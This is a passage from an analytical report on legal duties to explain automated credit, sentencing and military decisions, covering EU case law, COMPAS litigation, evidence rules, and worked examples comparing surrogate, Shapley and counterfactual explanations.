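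Neither article contains the word "explanation". It appears only in recital 71, an introductory paragraph that guides courts but is not binding by itself. This made it possible to argue that a company could describe its system in general terms without addressing the individual case.

### When a score is itself a decision

Many lenders buy credit scores from other companies. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), a lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to delete entries that she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but called the factors and their weights a trade secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

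If that argument had worked, nobody would have had to explain the score. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the number but said it had decided nothing, while the lender had decided but generally would not know how the number came about. The CJEU avoided this gap by asking whether the score itself met the three conditions in Article 22:

- There must be a decision. The term is broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay.
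- It must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score automatically.
- It must have legal or similarly significant effects. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

A score is therefore an automated decision in its own right if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The agency then needs one of the three exceptions and owes the explanation. The CJEU left a further question to the German court, which doubted that German law validly authorised this kind of scoring, and Michalsons, a law firm, describes the case as having gone back there. (SCHUFA introduced a new score in 2026, which a later section discusses.)

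The judgment does not specify how strong the reliance must be, though relying on the score in "almost all cases" is enough. If a loan officer overrules one low score in five after reading the file, it is unclear whether the reliance is strong enough, and a lender that claims real human judgment should be able to show how often its staff depart from the score. The loan example is easier because the lender refuses everyone with a score of 50 or more, so the score decides the outcome whoever calculates it.

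### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The second case concerns the content of the explanation. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a contract to a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court on the grounds of trade secrecy, but lost.

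The agency had told CK nothing about its method except that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her showed very good credit standing, but the assessment used by the phone company had found the opposite. When she tried to enforce the judgment, the Vienna city authorities rejected her application, saying the agency had explained enough, although it had added nothing since losing the case. She sued again, and the Vienna court asked the CJEU what a meaningful explanation must contain.

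In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives a person subject to an automated decision a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced in their case. The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, and the person must be able to understand which of their data it used. The CJEU derived this right from the right to contest a decision under Article 22, which nobody can sensibly exercise without knowing the reasons for the decision.

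The phrase "actually applied" is the closest EU law comes to requiring faithful explanations. The equal-weighting account may have correctly described some calculation, but apparently not the one that kept CK from getting her contract. If the Vienna court confirms that there were two results, the agency has to explain why they differ and how it reached the real one.

The company can also fail by sending too much. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed that CK receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The CJEU did not adopt this list. It held that neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficient explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible. But the company still has to explain the calculation, even if it is complicated.

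The CJEU added that, for profiling of this kind, the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. It said only that the national court "could" accept such an answer, and the passage is about whether the answer is clear enough. The duty to describe the procedure and principles remains, so it would go too far to read the passage as a general approval of counterfactual explanations.

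### Who gets to see the secret

Austrian law generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a business secret, but the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule. A company that thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must hand the material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the applicant may see. That could be all of the material or only part of it.

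This matters for testing as well as for secrecy. The Vienna court had asked whether CK must be able to verify that the explanation was true. Its expert thought she would need a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The CJEU gave her no direct right to such a list. On a reasonable reading, the applicant gets an explanation she can understand, and the authority gets what it needs to check whether that explanation is correct. An applicant can't tell a faithful explanation from a plausible one by reading it, so the explanation would be much less useful if the authority couldn't check it.

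The judgment does not specify which tests the authority should run. The record of test queries recommended for American lenders would be a good start here too. In March 2025, less than two weeks after the judgment, the Austrian authority sent the trade body for financial service providers a circular on requests about credit scores (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). It was meant to make companies aware of their obligations.

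### Consumer loans from November 2026

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions leave a gap when a member of staff makes the final decision. The new consumer credit law, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (European Parliament and Council, 2023), fills much of that gap. It applies to most consumer credit up to €100,000, including many "buy now, pay later" schemes, but not to mortgages. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023), member states had to adopt national laws to give the directive effect by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026.

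Article 18, which has the title *Obligation to assess the creditworthiness of the consumer* (European Parliament and Council, 2023), applies whenever the assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. It doesn't have to be fully automated. The consumer can then ask the lender for three things:

- a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision
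- a chance to express her own view
- a review of both the assessment and the decision.

A lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant without delay. If the assessment was automated, the lender must say so when it gives the refusal, and explain the applicant's right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision.

Recital 56 adds that the explanation should include "the main variables". Article 18 does not include those words, so a lender that left out the variables would not obviously break the law. However, it is hard to see how anyone could explain the logic of a score without naming its main inputs. The recital also makes clear that a review need not end with a loan.

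It is not settled what counts as a review. If an employee enters the same three facts into the same model, it will return 80 again. Article 18 describes the review as part of "human intervention", which suggests that the reviewer must look at the applicant's circumstances and have the power to change the outcome. This is an interpretation, and national laws or courts may require less. The reviewer needs a good explanation as much as the applicant does. A reviewer who knows that the refusal depends on a missed payment can ask whether the payment was really late, or whether a bank error caused it.

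### Does Article 86 apply yet?

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision was based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, such as one that assesses creditworthiness. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the right can still apply when a human made the final decision.

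In July 2026 the EU delayed many of the rules for high-risk systems. According to the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the main reasons were that technical standards were late, member states had been slow to set up supervisory bodies, and compliance had become a heavier burden than expected.

Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the amended timetable, under which the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026. Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which classify high-risk systems and set out most of the duties attached to them, apply to Annex III systems only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX and is not on the list of delayed provisions.

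On one reading, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. Law firms' descriptions of the general rule support this. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives that date for everything not already in force or postponed by the Omnibus, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) describes the delay as covering only individual obligations and certain types of system. The drafters exempted a single paragraph of Article 6 from the delay, so they could easily have added Article 86 to the list of postponed provisions if they had wanted to. A shortage of technical standards is also a weak reason to delay explaining a decision, such as a loan refusal, to the person affected.

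The other reading is based on the words "high-risk AI system". Article 6 makes the systems in Annex III high-risk, but the relevant part of it is delayed until December 2027. A lender could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until then, so Article 86 does not yet apply. Article 26(11) also requires deployers to inform people that they are subject to a high-risk system. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* (2026) lists that duty as having a grace period, which supports this reading because it would be odd to give people a right to an explanation more than a year before anyone has to tell them that the system exists.

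No court has yet decided between these two readings. The timetable supports the first, and the definitions support the second. The system's age may also matter, because the Act has a separate grace period for some systems already in use (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

Whether Article 86 applies matters little to the refused applicant, because Article 86(3) limits the right to cases where other EU law does not already provide it, and she can use the GDPR and, from November, the new consumer credit directive. It matters more to someone whose mortgage application a loan officer refused after looking at a score. That directive does not cover mortgages, and the officer's involvement may take the decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. A lender in that position would be wise to answer as if Article 86 applied, since it would need much the same information for its other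 customers.

### Three drafts for the refused applicant

Suppose the applicant from the loan example asks for an explanation. She has a high debt ratio, a missed payment and a short credit history, and scores 80 when the limit is 50. The lender has drafted three replies.

The first draft uses a surrogate's weights: "Your debt ratio counted for 52 points, your missed payment for 32 and your short credit history for 10." These figures come from the LIME fit with quarter weights and describe the surrogate's calculation, which the lender never used to refuse her. A different neighbourhood would have given different weights. A court could reject this draft for the same reason as the equal-weighting account in the Austrian case. Once tested on the real model, a surrogate may help the lender find the main variables, but the lender shouldn't present the surrogate's weights as the procedure it applied.

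The second draft uses Shapley values: "Compared with an applicant who has none of these problems, your debt ratio added 40 points, your missed payment 20 and your short credit history 10." This correctly divides the difference between two outputs of the actual model. It includes the data used and, unlike most such statements, the comparison, so it could meet the part of each duty that concerns the main variables or elements. But it leaves out how those variables work together. She might therefore think that the missed payment made no difference to the refusal and decide not to dispute it, even if the bank had recorded the payment as late by mistake and she could have won.

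The third draft is the counterfactual: "Without the missed payment, you would have scored 40 and we would have granted the loan." The lender can confirm this by changing one entry in her file and running the model again. The draft is close to the example the CJEU gave, and she can see from it exactly what to contest. But it is incomplete on its own, because it omits that a lower debt ratio would also have got her the loan and that the model used her credit history.

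The table compares the three drafts with the three duties. Its entries are all interpretations, because no court has ruled on answers like these.

| Draft | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 (if it applies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's weights | Probably fails alone, as it describes a different calculation | May help to identify the main variables after testing | May help to identify the main elements after testing |
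| Shapley values | Shows which data counted, but not how they combined | Covers the main variables, but not their effect on the decision | Covers the main elements of the score, but not the system's role |
| Counterfactual | Closest to the CJEU's example, but needs the data used and the principles | Shows an effect on the decision, but needs the logic and the other variables | Shows one main element, but needs the system's role and the others |

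None of the drafts is enough alone, but it takes only a few more sentences to turn the third into a full answer:

> A computer model gave your application 80 points. We refuse all applications with 50 or more, and no member of staff was involved. The model used three facts: your debt ratio is high, you have missed a payment, and your credit history is short. It adds points for a missed payment only when the debt ratio is also high. Each of the following scores assumes that everything else stayed the same. Without the missed payment, you would have scored 40 and we would have granted the loan. With a lower debt ratio, you would have scored 20 and we would have granted the loan. With a longer credit history, you would have scored 70 and we would still have refused. If any of these facts is wrong, or there is something we should know about them, you can tell us and ask for a member of staff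 to review the decision.

The last item in the list changes nothing, but it is useful because it shows her that her credit history was not the problem. Testing every variable in the same way also limits the lender's freedom to choose, and Bordt and colleagues saw that freedom as the main weakness of such explanations.

A real model might have hundreds of inputs. The lender would then have to group them and report the groups that matter most, and attributions are a reasonable way to find candidates. For numerical inputs, it should report amounts. For example, if the model treats a debt ratio above 40% as high and the applicant's is 46%, the lender should tell her that she would have been approved at 40%. It should find that figure by running the model with different debt ratios, because a slope estimated near 46% may not hold down to 40%.

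### Why ask the real model

Querying the model gives an answer that comes from the procedure the lender actually applied. The lender does not have to choose a neighbourhood or divide credit between the debt ratio and the missed payment. A regulator can repeat the query and check whether the result is 40, so a false statement is easy to expose. The query has to use the same version of the model and the same limit as on the day of the refusal, so the lender has to keep both.

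A few queries also reveal less than the formula would. The applicant learns three scores besides her own, which would tell her very little about a model with hundreds of inputs. In the loan example they reveal nearly everything, because the formula is so short. If the lender thinks even these scores would give away a secret, it can't just refuse to answer and has to put the case to the authority or court.

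The query assumes that the other facts stay the same, so the answer is true of the model but doesn't predict what would happen in her life. The answer also doesn't show that the lender's rule is fair or lawful. A score could rely on a stand-in for ethnic origin and still produce correct counterfactuals. Proving discrimination takes other evidence, discussed in the next section.

When the score comes from an agency, the agency and the lender may each have only part of the information needed for the counterfactual. The agency can work out that she would have scored 40 without the missed payment, but may not know that this lender approves anyone below 50. The lender knows its limit but can't run the agency's model. After the SCHUFA judgment, the agency may owe her an explanation of the score under the GDPR, and from November the lender owes her one under the consumer credit rules. If each answers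 only from what it knows, she could receive two correct letters and still not find out that she would have got the loan without the missed payment. A lender that buys scores should therefore have a contract that lets it send changed files to the agency and receive the new scores.

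## Using an approximate explanation as evidence in court

A refused applicant who sues may put the lender's explanation in front of a judge, and so may the lender. What the explanation has to show depends on the claim it supports:

| Claim | What must be true | Evidence in the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Why the lender refused this applicant | The explanation is right about her case and about the version of the model that scored her | Rerun her file without the missed payment and see the score fall from 80 to 40 |
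| The score discriminates | The model uses a protected characteristic such as ethnic origin, or its results put a group at an unjustified disadvantage | Change the recorded origin in many files and rerun them, and compare refusal rates between groups |
| The score is reliable | It predicts well enough for people like her | Compare past scores with actual defaults |

An attribution for one applicant is mainly relevant to why she was refused. It may suggest which groups to compare, but it can't replace the comparison. It also can't show that a score is reliable, because an explanation can describe a useless model perfectly.

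### A prison sentence and a secret score

Wisconsin prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, the proprietary tool for predicting reoffending, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. It also warned that the scores were not intended for deciding whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. The judge cited the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record on supervision, when he ruled out probation. His sentences included six years of initial confinement.

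Loomis argued that he couldn't check the scores because Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, kept the weights secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this argument in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could see the scores and check the 21 questions and answers about his criminal record that came with them. The trial judge had also given independent reasons for the sentence.

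The court did limit how judges may use the scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be, and may not treat them as the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision. Any sentencing report that includes the scores must warn the judge about the secret weights, the lack of a validation study for Wisconsin, the doubts about how the tool classifies minority offenders, and the need to keep updating it.

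Being able to check the inputs is less useful than the court suggested. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, describe the case of Glenn Rodríguez, who was denied parole after COMPAS calculated his score from incorrect data. He found the mistake later but couldn't show that it had affected his score. Someone with access to COMPAS could have checked this with one query, by entering the correct answer and running it again. The refused loan applicant would need the same kind of query to find out whether correcting an error in her file would change the decision.

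### How a fitted model became a claim about race

ProPublica had no access to the formula either, but it obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) describes a logistic regression fitted to the scores of 6,172 defendants. The regression predicted whether COMPAS had rated a person above low risk, using race, sex, age, prior offences, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person later reoffended. In this report's terms, it is a global surrogate. Its weight for Black defendants was 0.477, and ProPublica reported that they were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, other things being equal.

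The 45% figure depends on the reference input. In the surrogate, a white man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and does not reoffend has an 18% chance of a higher score. A Black man with the same record has a 26% chance, which is 45% more. If both men have ten prior offences, the chances rise to 76% for the white man and 84% for the Black man, which is 10% more.

A more serious problem is that the surrogate's weight on race shows how COMPAS treats race only if the surrogate has the right form and includes every feature that matters. Rudin and colleagues dispute that it meets either condition.

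Northpointe's documentation describes each score as a weighted sum, in which every extra year of age lowers the score by the same amount. To test this, Rudin and colleagues looked at the lowest score at each age. They assumed that, at most ages, at least one person had the least risky answers to everything else, so that the lowest score reflected age alone. The lowest scores should then have fallen in a straight line with age, but the decline slowed as people got older. The general reoffending score, before its conversion to a ten-point scale, fell by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.032 a year up to 50 and by 0.021 a year after that.

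This matters for race because the Black defendants were younger, with a median age of 27 against 33 for white defendants. If a surrogate gets the effect of age wrong, part of the error can end up in its weight for race. ProPublica's published table sorts age into three bands (under 25, 25 to 45 and over 45), so Rudin and colleagues' criticism that ProPublica assumed a linear effect of age is incorrect as stated. But the bands cause a similar error. Both medians fall in the middle band, so the surrogate treats a 27-year-old and a 33-year-old as the same age, although the bent line puts them 0.34 points apart.

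A made-up score shows how this turns into a false claim. Suppose the score is 60 minus age, and the people in the middle band average 30 years old in group A and 36 in group B. A surrogate given only the band and the group will add 6 points for belonging to group A. The groups' average scores in that band do differ by 6 points, but it is false to say that the score adds 6 points for group A, because the score depends only on age. If an opposing expert refits the surrogate with exact ages, the 6 points will disappear.

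Rudin and colleagues then subtracted their age curve from the COMPAS scores and tried to predict what was left, with and without race. Adding race reduced the typical error of a boosted-tree model only from 0.520 to 0.506. They hypothesise that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. But even a noticeable effect can change the error only slightly. If two racial groups are equal in size and race is unrelated to the other inputs, ignoring a constant gap of b points between them adds b²/4 to the squared error. The improvement here would then correspond to a gap of about 0.24 points, as much as a four-year age difference changes a young defendant's score.

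Their data also lacked all 22 questions behind two parts of the COMPAS questionnaire, one on work and education and the other on substance abuse. They acknowledge that nobody can verify their hypotheses without the formula. The number of inputs is also in dispute. Rudin and colleagues say COMPAS is based on 137 variables, but equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, the company's reply to a different study, states that most of these measure a person's needs and don't enter the risk score.

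The narrower conclusion, that a surrogate model's good fit can't show whether COMPAS uses race, is much better supported, because surrogates with and without race fit its scores almost equally well.

ProPublica's other main finding, about COMPAS's errors, doesn't depend on a surrogate, because anyone with the scores and arrest records can count them. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. This is the finding the Wisconsin Supreme Court cited, though ProPublica published it seven weeks after the oral argument. The court noted that Northpointe disputed it and that judges were not able to assess the research.

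Unequal error rates don't show that a score uses race either. Rudin and colleagues found gaps in error rates of about 10 percentage points with a rule that used only age and predicted a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under. But unequal results can matter in discrimination law even when the model never uses the protected characteristic.

### Proving discrimination in Europe

European Union law distinguishes between direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, and indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods*, asked whether the results of post-hoc methods could meet these legal definitions at first sight. They argue that the methods are useful in many cases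 but can't guarantee correct insights, and that nobody should rely on them alone to ensure that high-stakes decisions are fair.

The loan example supports this, because each side has a method that suits it. The model never receives an applicant's ethnic origin. Suppose 30% of minority applicants and 10% of other applicants have both a high debt ratio and a missed payment, and are therefore refused. An interventional Shapley value for origin would be zero for every applicant, which is correct and helps the lender against a claim that the model used origin directly. It does not answer a claim of indirect discrimination, for which the applicant needs the refusal rates. A surrogate that uses origin to predict refusals would add 20 percentage points for minority applicants, which would be just as misleading because it would suggest that the model used origin.

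An explanation can still help the court identify the rule behind the gap. Once the court knows that the combination of debt and a missed payment produces all the refusals, it can ask the lender to justify using that combination.

If the model receives ethnic origin as an input, changing that entry in real files and rerunning the model on them gives better evidence. A changed decision is strong evidence that the model uses ethnic origin directly, but an unchanged one doesn't rule out the use of a stand-in such as the postcode.

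The burden of proof in EU discrimination cases makes approximate explanations more useful. A claimant first has to establish facts that allow the court to presume discrimination, and the defendant then has to disprove it. A feature's weight in a surrogate model, together with unequal loan refusal rates, might help a claimant establish that presumption. The lender, which has the actual model, would then have to produce better evidence.

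### Are these explanations insincere?

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, an article in the *Minnesota Law Review*, argue that post-hoc explanations are often unfit for legal use and call the algorithms that produce them "insincere-by-design". Nicholson Price's 2025 review for Jotwell, a website where legal scholars recommend recent work, sets out the reasoning roughly as follows:

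1. People ask for an explanation because the main model is too complicated to understand.
2. A useful explanation has to be simple, so it can't be the model's own calculation.
3. It therefore offers a plausible reason for the decision, with no guarantee that this was the actual reason.
4. A reason that is merely plausible can't reliably show people what to change, reveal the real basis of the decision or justify blaming anyone for it.

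In Price's example, a prisoner who is refused parole for this kind of reason will find it hard to know how to improve his chances next time.

Much of the evidence supports Babic and Cohen. In the FinRegLab study of credit models, about a third of applicants got reasons that had nothing in common with the changes suggested to them. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that some attributions can't show which way to change a feature.

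But the third step doesn't hold for every explanation, because a short statement about a complicated model can be exactly true. A counterfactual from the real model, like the one about the missed payment, omits most of the calculation without misstating any of it. And if a counterfactual shows that changing only the recorded ethnic origin reverses a refusal, a court has good grounds to condemn the decision, even if nobody can follow the rest of the calculation.

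Price also expects people to lose trust when they compare their explanations and find different rules. That may happen, but different explanations can all be correct when features interact, as they do in the loan example.

In their August 2023 draft, Babic and Cohen wrote that prevailing explanations are incapable of guiding action, revealing actual reasons or supporting blame. The published article adds the word "often", which makes the claim easier to defend. The claim is most convincing when someone presents a surrogate's weights as the model's reasons. Even then, the person presenting them is the one being insincere. An expert who tells the court that the weights come from a surrogate, and how often it is wrong, is not being insincere, though the evidence may be weak.

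### Testing, error rates and access

Loomis also argued that COMPAS would fail the test for expert evidence at a trial. The Wisconsin court didn't decide this, because the rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing. In a federal trial, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts, use reliable methods, and apply them reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court suggested questions for judging a method, including whether anyone has tested it and what its known or potential error rate is.

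When a party offers an explanation, the court has to ask these questions about both the main model and the explanation method. COMPAS shows why a model needs to be tested on the population it will be used on. According to the Wisconsin court, a New York study found COMPAS's accuracy satisfactory. A 2007 report for California's prison service found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there, and a 2010 study found that its general scale met the usual standard but its violence scale did not. Wisconsin had not finished its own study. In ProPublica's data, 61% of the people whom COMPAS rated medium or high risk reoffended within two years.

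An explanation method has no single error rate, because its errors depend on the model and the question. An expert can measure how often a surrogate's prediction differs from the model's decision for people like the applicant, and can run the other tests described earlier. But for a claim such as "this score uses race", someone without access to the model can't calculate an error rate, because they have no right answer to compare the claim with. ProPublica had this problem, as did Rudin and colleagues.

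Access for the other side is therefore essential. National Law Review's *AI Forensic Tools* (2026) notes that many vendors are reluctant to reveal their methods, though a hearing on reliability would probably require error rates, validation studies and details of the training data. To check an explanation of one decision, an opposing expert may need only the records recommended earlier for lenders and permission to submit changed files to the model, not the full formula. A judge can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees the results. If the party that owns the model refuses even this limited access, nobody else can test the explanation, and the court has good reason to give it little weight.

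### Where proposed Rule 707 stands

Rule 702 covers expert witnesses, but a party can also offer a computer's output without one. *AI Forensic Tools* explains that the party now usually has to show only that the output is relevant and authentic. Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to machine-generated evidence if the same evidence would have to meet them when given by a witness. It would exempt the output of basic scientific instruments.

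The rule is not in force. Williams's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026), in the National Law Review, describes its history. The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment; the Justice Department dissented. In June 2026 the Standing Committee, which reviews the advisory committee's proposals, sent it back for revision and further study. The advisory committee heard from expert panels in Boston on 15 October 2026. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the panellists struggled to distinguish "AI-generated" evidence from the ordinary use of software.

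Williams reports that the Justice Department thinks Rule 702 already covers such evidence, and LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association calls the proposal redundant. The American Association for Justice objects that the proposal could make routine evidence such as location data harder to admit. Testimony submitted to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) for its January hearing urged the committee to write standards for machines instead of borrowing language meant for human experts. This last objection is especially relevant to post-hoc explanations because "reliable principles and methods" could refer to the main model, the explanation software or both.

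Even if the committees adopt Rule 707, it may affect scores more than explanations of them. An expert who ran the software will usually present the attribution in court, and Rule 702 already applies to that expert. Rule 707 would matter if a party offered an automatically generated list of reasons with no expert to answer questions about it.

### Explanations that discourage appeals

An explanation can also affect whether people challenge a decision. Researchers from University College Dublin's business school and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had used AI to help decide a case against them. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. UCD Smurfit School's press release on the study, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, reports the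 results on seven-point scales. Average confidence in the reliability of the process was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. The average intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with an explanation of the process and 4.33 with an explanation of the outcome, all above the midpoint of the scale.

The press release mentions no test of whether the explanations were accurate, and the participants couldn't check because they were judging an imaginary case. The results show that explanations can make a decision more acceptable, but not that people can tell a faithful explanation from a plausible one that isn't faithful. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust, and a court can treat people with respect while giving them a false explanation.

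A follow-up study could give one group a deliberately false explanation. If that group's intention to appeal fell just as much, courts could no longer treat fewer appeals as a sign that their explanations were good. Some of the people who decided not to appeal might have been the only ones able to discover the error.

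## Explaining an AI-assisted use of force to other states

A state that attacks another usually has to give its reasons to governments that can't see its evidence or order it to hand over its model. Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, consider what happens when an algorithm's output is one of those reasons. The United Nations Charter allows force in self-defence if an armed attack occurs. A number of states and scholars also accept force against an attack that is about to happen, and some accept it even earlier. A government that acts first must therefore estimate how likely the attack is, and Deeks and colleagues expect governments to rely increasingly on machine learning to do so.

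A government that uses force with the help of AI may have to answer to the UN Security Council, its allies, other states, and the public at home and abroad. In a few cases another state could take it to the International Court of Justice. Deeks and colleagues doubt that other states or the public will accept "We went to war because the computer told us to." They want algorithms that list the factors behind a warning and the weight given to each. Leaders would then see that a 90% estimate came from satellite images of troop movements, the stockpiling of weapons and the other state's past behaviour.

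Deeks and colleagues give several reasons to show how an algorithm weighed its inputs. Leaders may defer to a percentage without knowing where it came from, but seeing the factors behind it lets them add what they know and notice what is missing. Openness can also persuade other states that an attack was legitimate, as they say it did after Israel's strike on the al Kibar facility in Syria, though that example involved disclosing information, not the weights in a model. A state is also responsible for what its algorithm does, just as it is for what its officials do, and a record of how the algorithm weighed its inputs may be easier to follow than an official's appeal to experience or intuition.

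Deeks and colleagues identify several limits to this approach. The list of inputs may be too long, and the relationships between them too complicated, for anyone to follow. States hide their intelligence sources and may not want to admit that they used an algorithm at all. A model would also have relatively few recognised armed attacks since 1945 to learn from. A state may also move troops only as a bluff, as Iraq did near the Kuwaiti border in the 1990s.

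### A warning that reads 90%

Even a short and accurate list of weights can fail to answer an ally's question. Suppose a made-up warning system estimates the chance that a neighbouring state will attack within a week, using satellite imagery, an intercepted message and social media posts:

| Evidence available | Reading |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Social media only | 20% |
| Imagery, the intercept or both | 80% |
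| Imagery, the intercept or both, plus social media | 90% |

With all three sources, the system outputs 90%, 80 points more than with no evidence. The Shapley values are 35 for the imagery, 35 for the intercept and 10 for social media. The imagery and the intercept split 70 points equally because either alone can add all 70.

An ally's analysts suspect that the intercept is a forgery, and they want to know what the system would report without it. If the government reruns the system without the intercept, the reading is still 90%, because the imagery is enough to produce it. If the analysts instead subtract the intercept's 35 points from 90, they get 55%, which is wrong. The 35 is an average of two cases. Without imagery, the intercept adds 70 points, raising the reading from 20% to 90%, and with imagery it adds zero. The ally is asking only about the case with imagery.

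Two other systems would produce exactly the same list of weights:

| How the system combines imagery and the intercept | Shapley values | Reading without the intercept | Reading without either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough to add 70 points | 35, 35, 10 | 90% | 20% |
| Each adds 35 points | 35, 35, 10 | 55% | 20% |
| Only both together add 70 points | 35, 35, 10 | 20% | 20% |

If the government has said it would act only on a reading of 75% or more, the ally's doubt doesn't affect the case for force under the first system but defeats it under the other two. The ally can't tell from the weights which of the three systems it is dealing with.

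Rerunning the system without the intercept also has a limit. It shows what the reading would have been if the intercept had never arrived, but if the intercept was forged, the same people may have planted other evidence. Deeks and colleagues describe an attacker who launches a cyber attack through a third state's computers, then adds fake communications, forged video and automated social media accounts so that the victim's algorithm attributes the attack to the third state. The ally should therefore ask for reruns that remove everything one deceiver could have produced. The example system still reads 80% without the intercept and social media, but would read only 10% without the satellite imagery as well, so the ally's analysts should spend their time on the imagery.

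The reruns also don't show that 90% was the right figure, and past performance may not show it either, because few governments will ever have even five such warnings to check. If a system had given five and an attack had followed each time, a system whose 90% warnings were right only 60% of the time would still match that record about 8% of the time (0.6⁵).

### Secret sources and no judge

In the domestic cases described earlier, a judge could let an opposing expert submit changed files to a lender's model and restrict who saw the results. Disputes between states usually have no one with that power. The members of the Security Council are governments with their own interests, and only some disputes reach the International Court of Justice. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, expects these systems to remain highly classified, which makes outside evaluation difficult.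 It also expects armed forces to prefer voluntary measures that give their own operators a general understanding of a system but do not fully address accountability.

Publishing the list of weights can expose a secret source, but a counterfactual can protect that source when the other evidence is sufficient. The entry "Intercept: 35 points" would reveal to the neighbouring state that someone is reading its messages. In the example, the government could instead state that imagery and social media alone would have produced a reading of 90%, which is true and doesn't mention the intercept. Under the system that needs both sources, the reading without the intercept is only 20%, so the government could not use this explanation.

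Like the lender that chooses its own comparison, the government explaining its use of force benefits from a favourable explanation. Suppose the imagery arrived on Monday, and the intercept and the social media posts on Tuesday. The reading rose from 80% on Monday to 90% on Tuesday. A comparison of the two days credits all 10 points to the social media posts and none to the intercept or the imagery. A government that wanted to divert attention from doubtful satellite pictures could publish this comparison using only accurate numbers.

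Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, discuss AI systems that give commanders strategies they can't understand. They warn that such a system may supply a comforting explanation with little connection to its actual calculation, and that nobody will have time to check it during a war. They would rather compare the outputs of several independently developed systems and bring in a human when those outputs disagree. Artillery crews already do something similar when they fire only if separate calculations agree.

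This is a sensible safeguard against a fault in one model, but it protects less well against bad evidence. Two systems from different developers may agree because both received the same forged intercept. Gunners can also see where a shell lands and correct their aim, but a government that attacks first may never find out whether its neighbour was going to attack.

Before a crisis, allies could agree which sources to remove, singly and in combination, and the system could calculate its reading with each set removed whenever it issued a warning. Three sources require only eight readings, but if there were many more sources, the allies would have to group them. An ally that received the readings would still have to trust that they came from the real system, unless it had enough access to calculate some of them itself.

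### Explaining the choice of a target

Once fighting starts, international humanitarian law governs each attack. Scott Sullivan, a professor at the US Military Academy, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) that three of the law's principles require commanders to understand why an AI system recommends a target.

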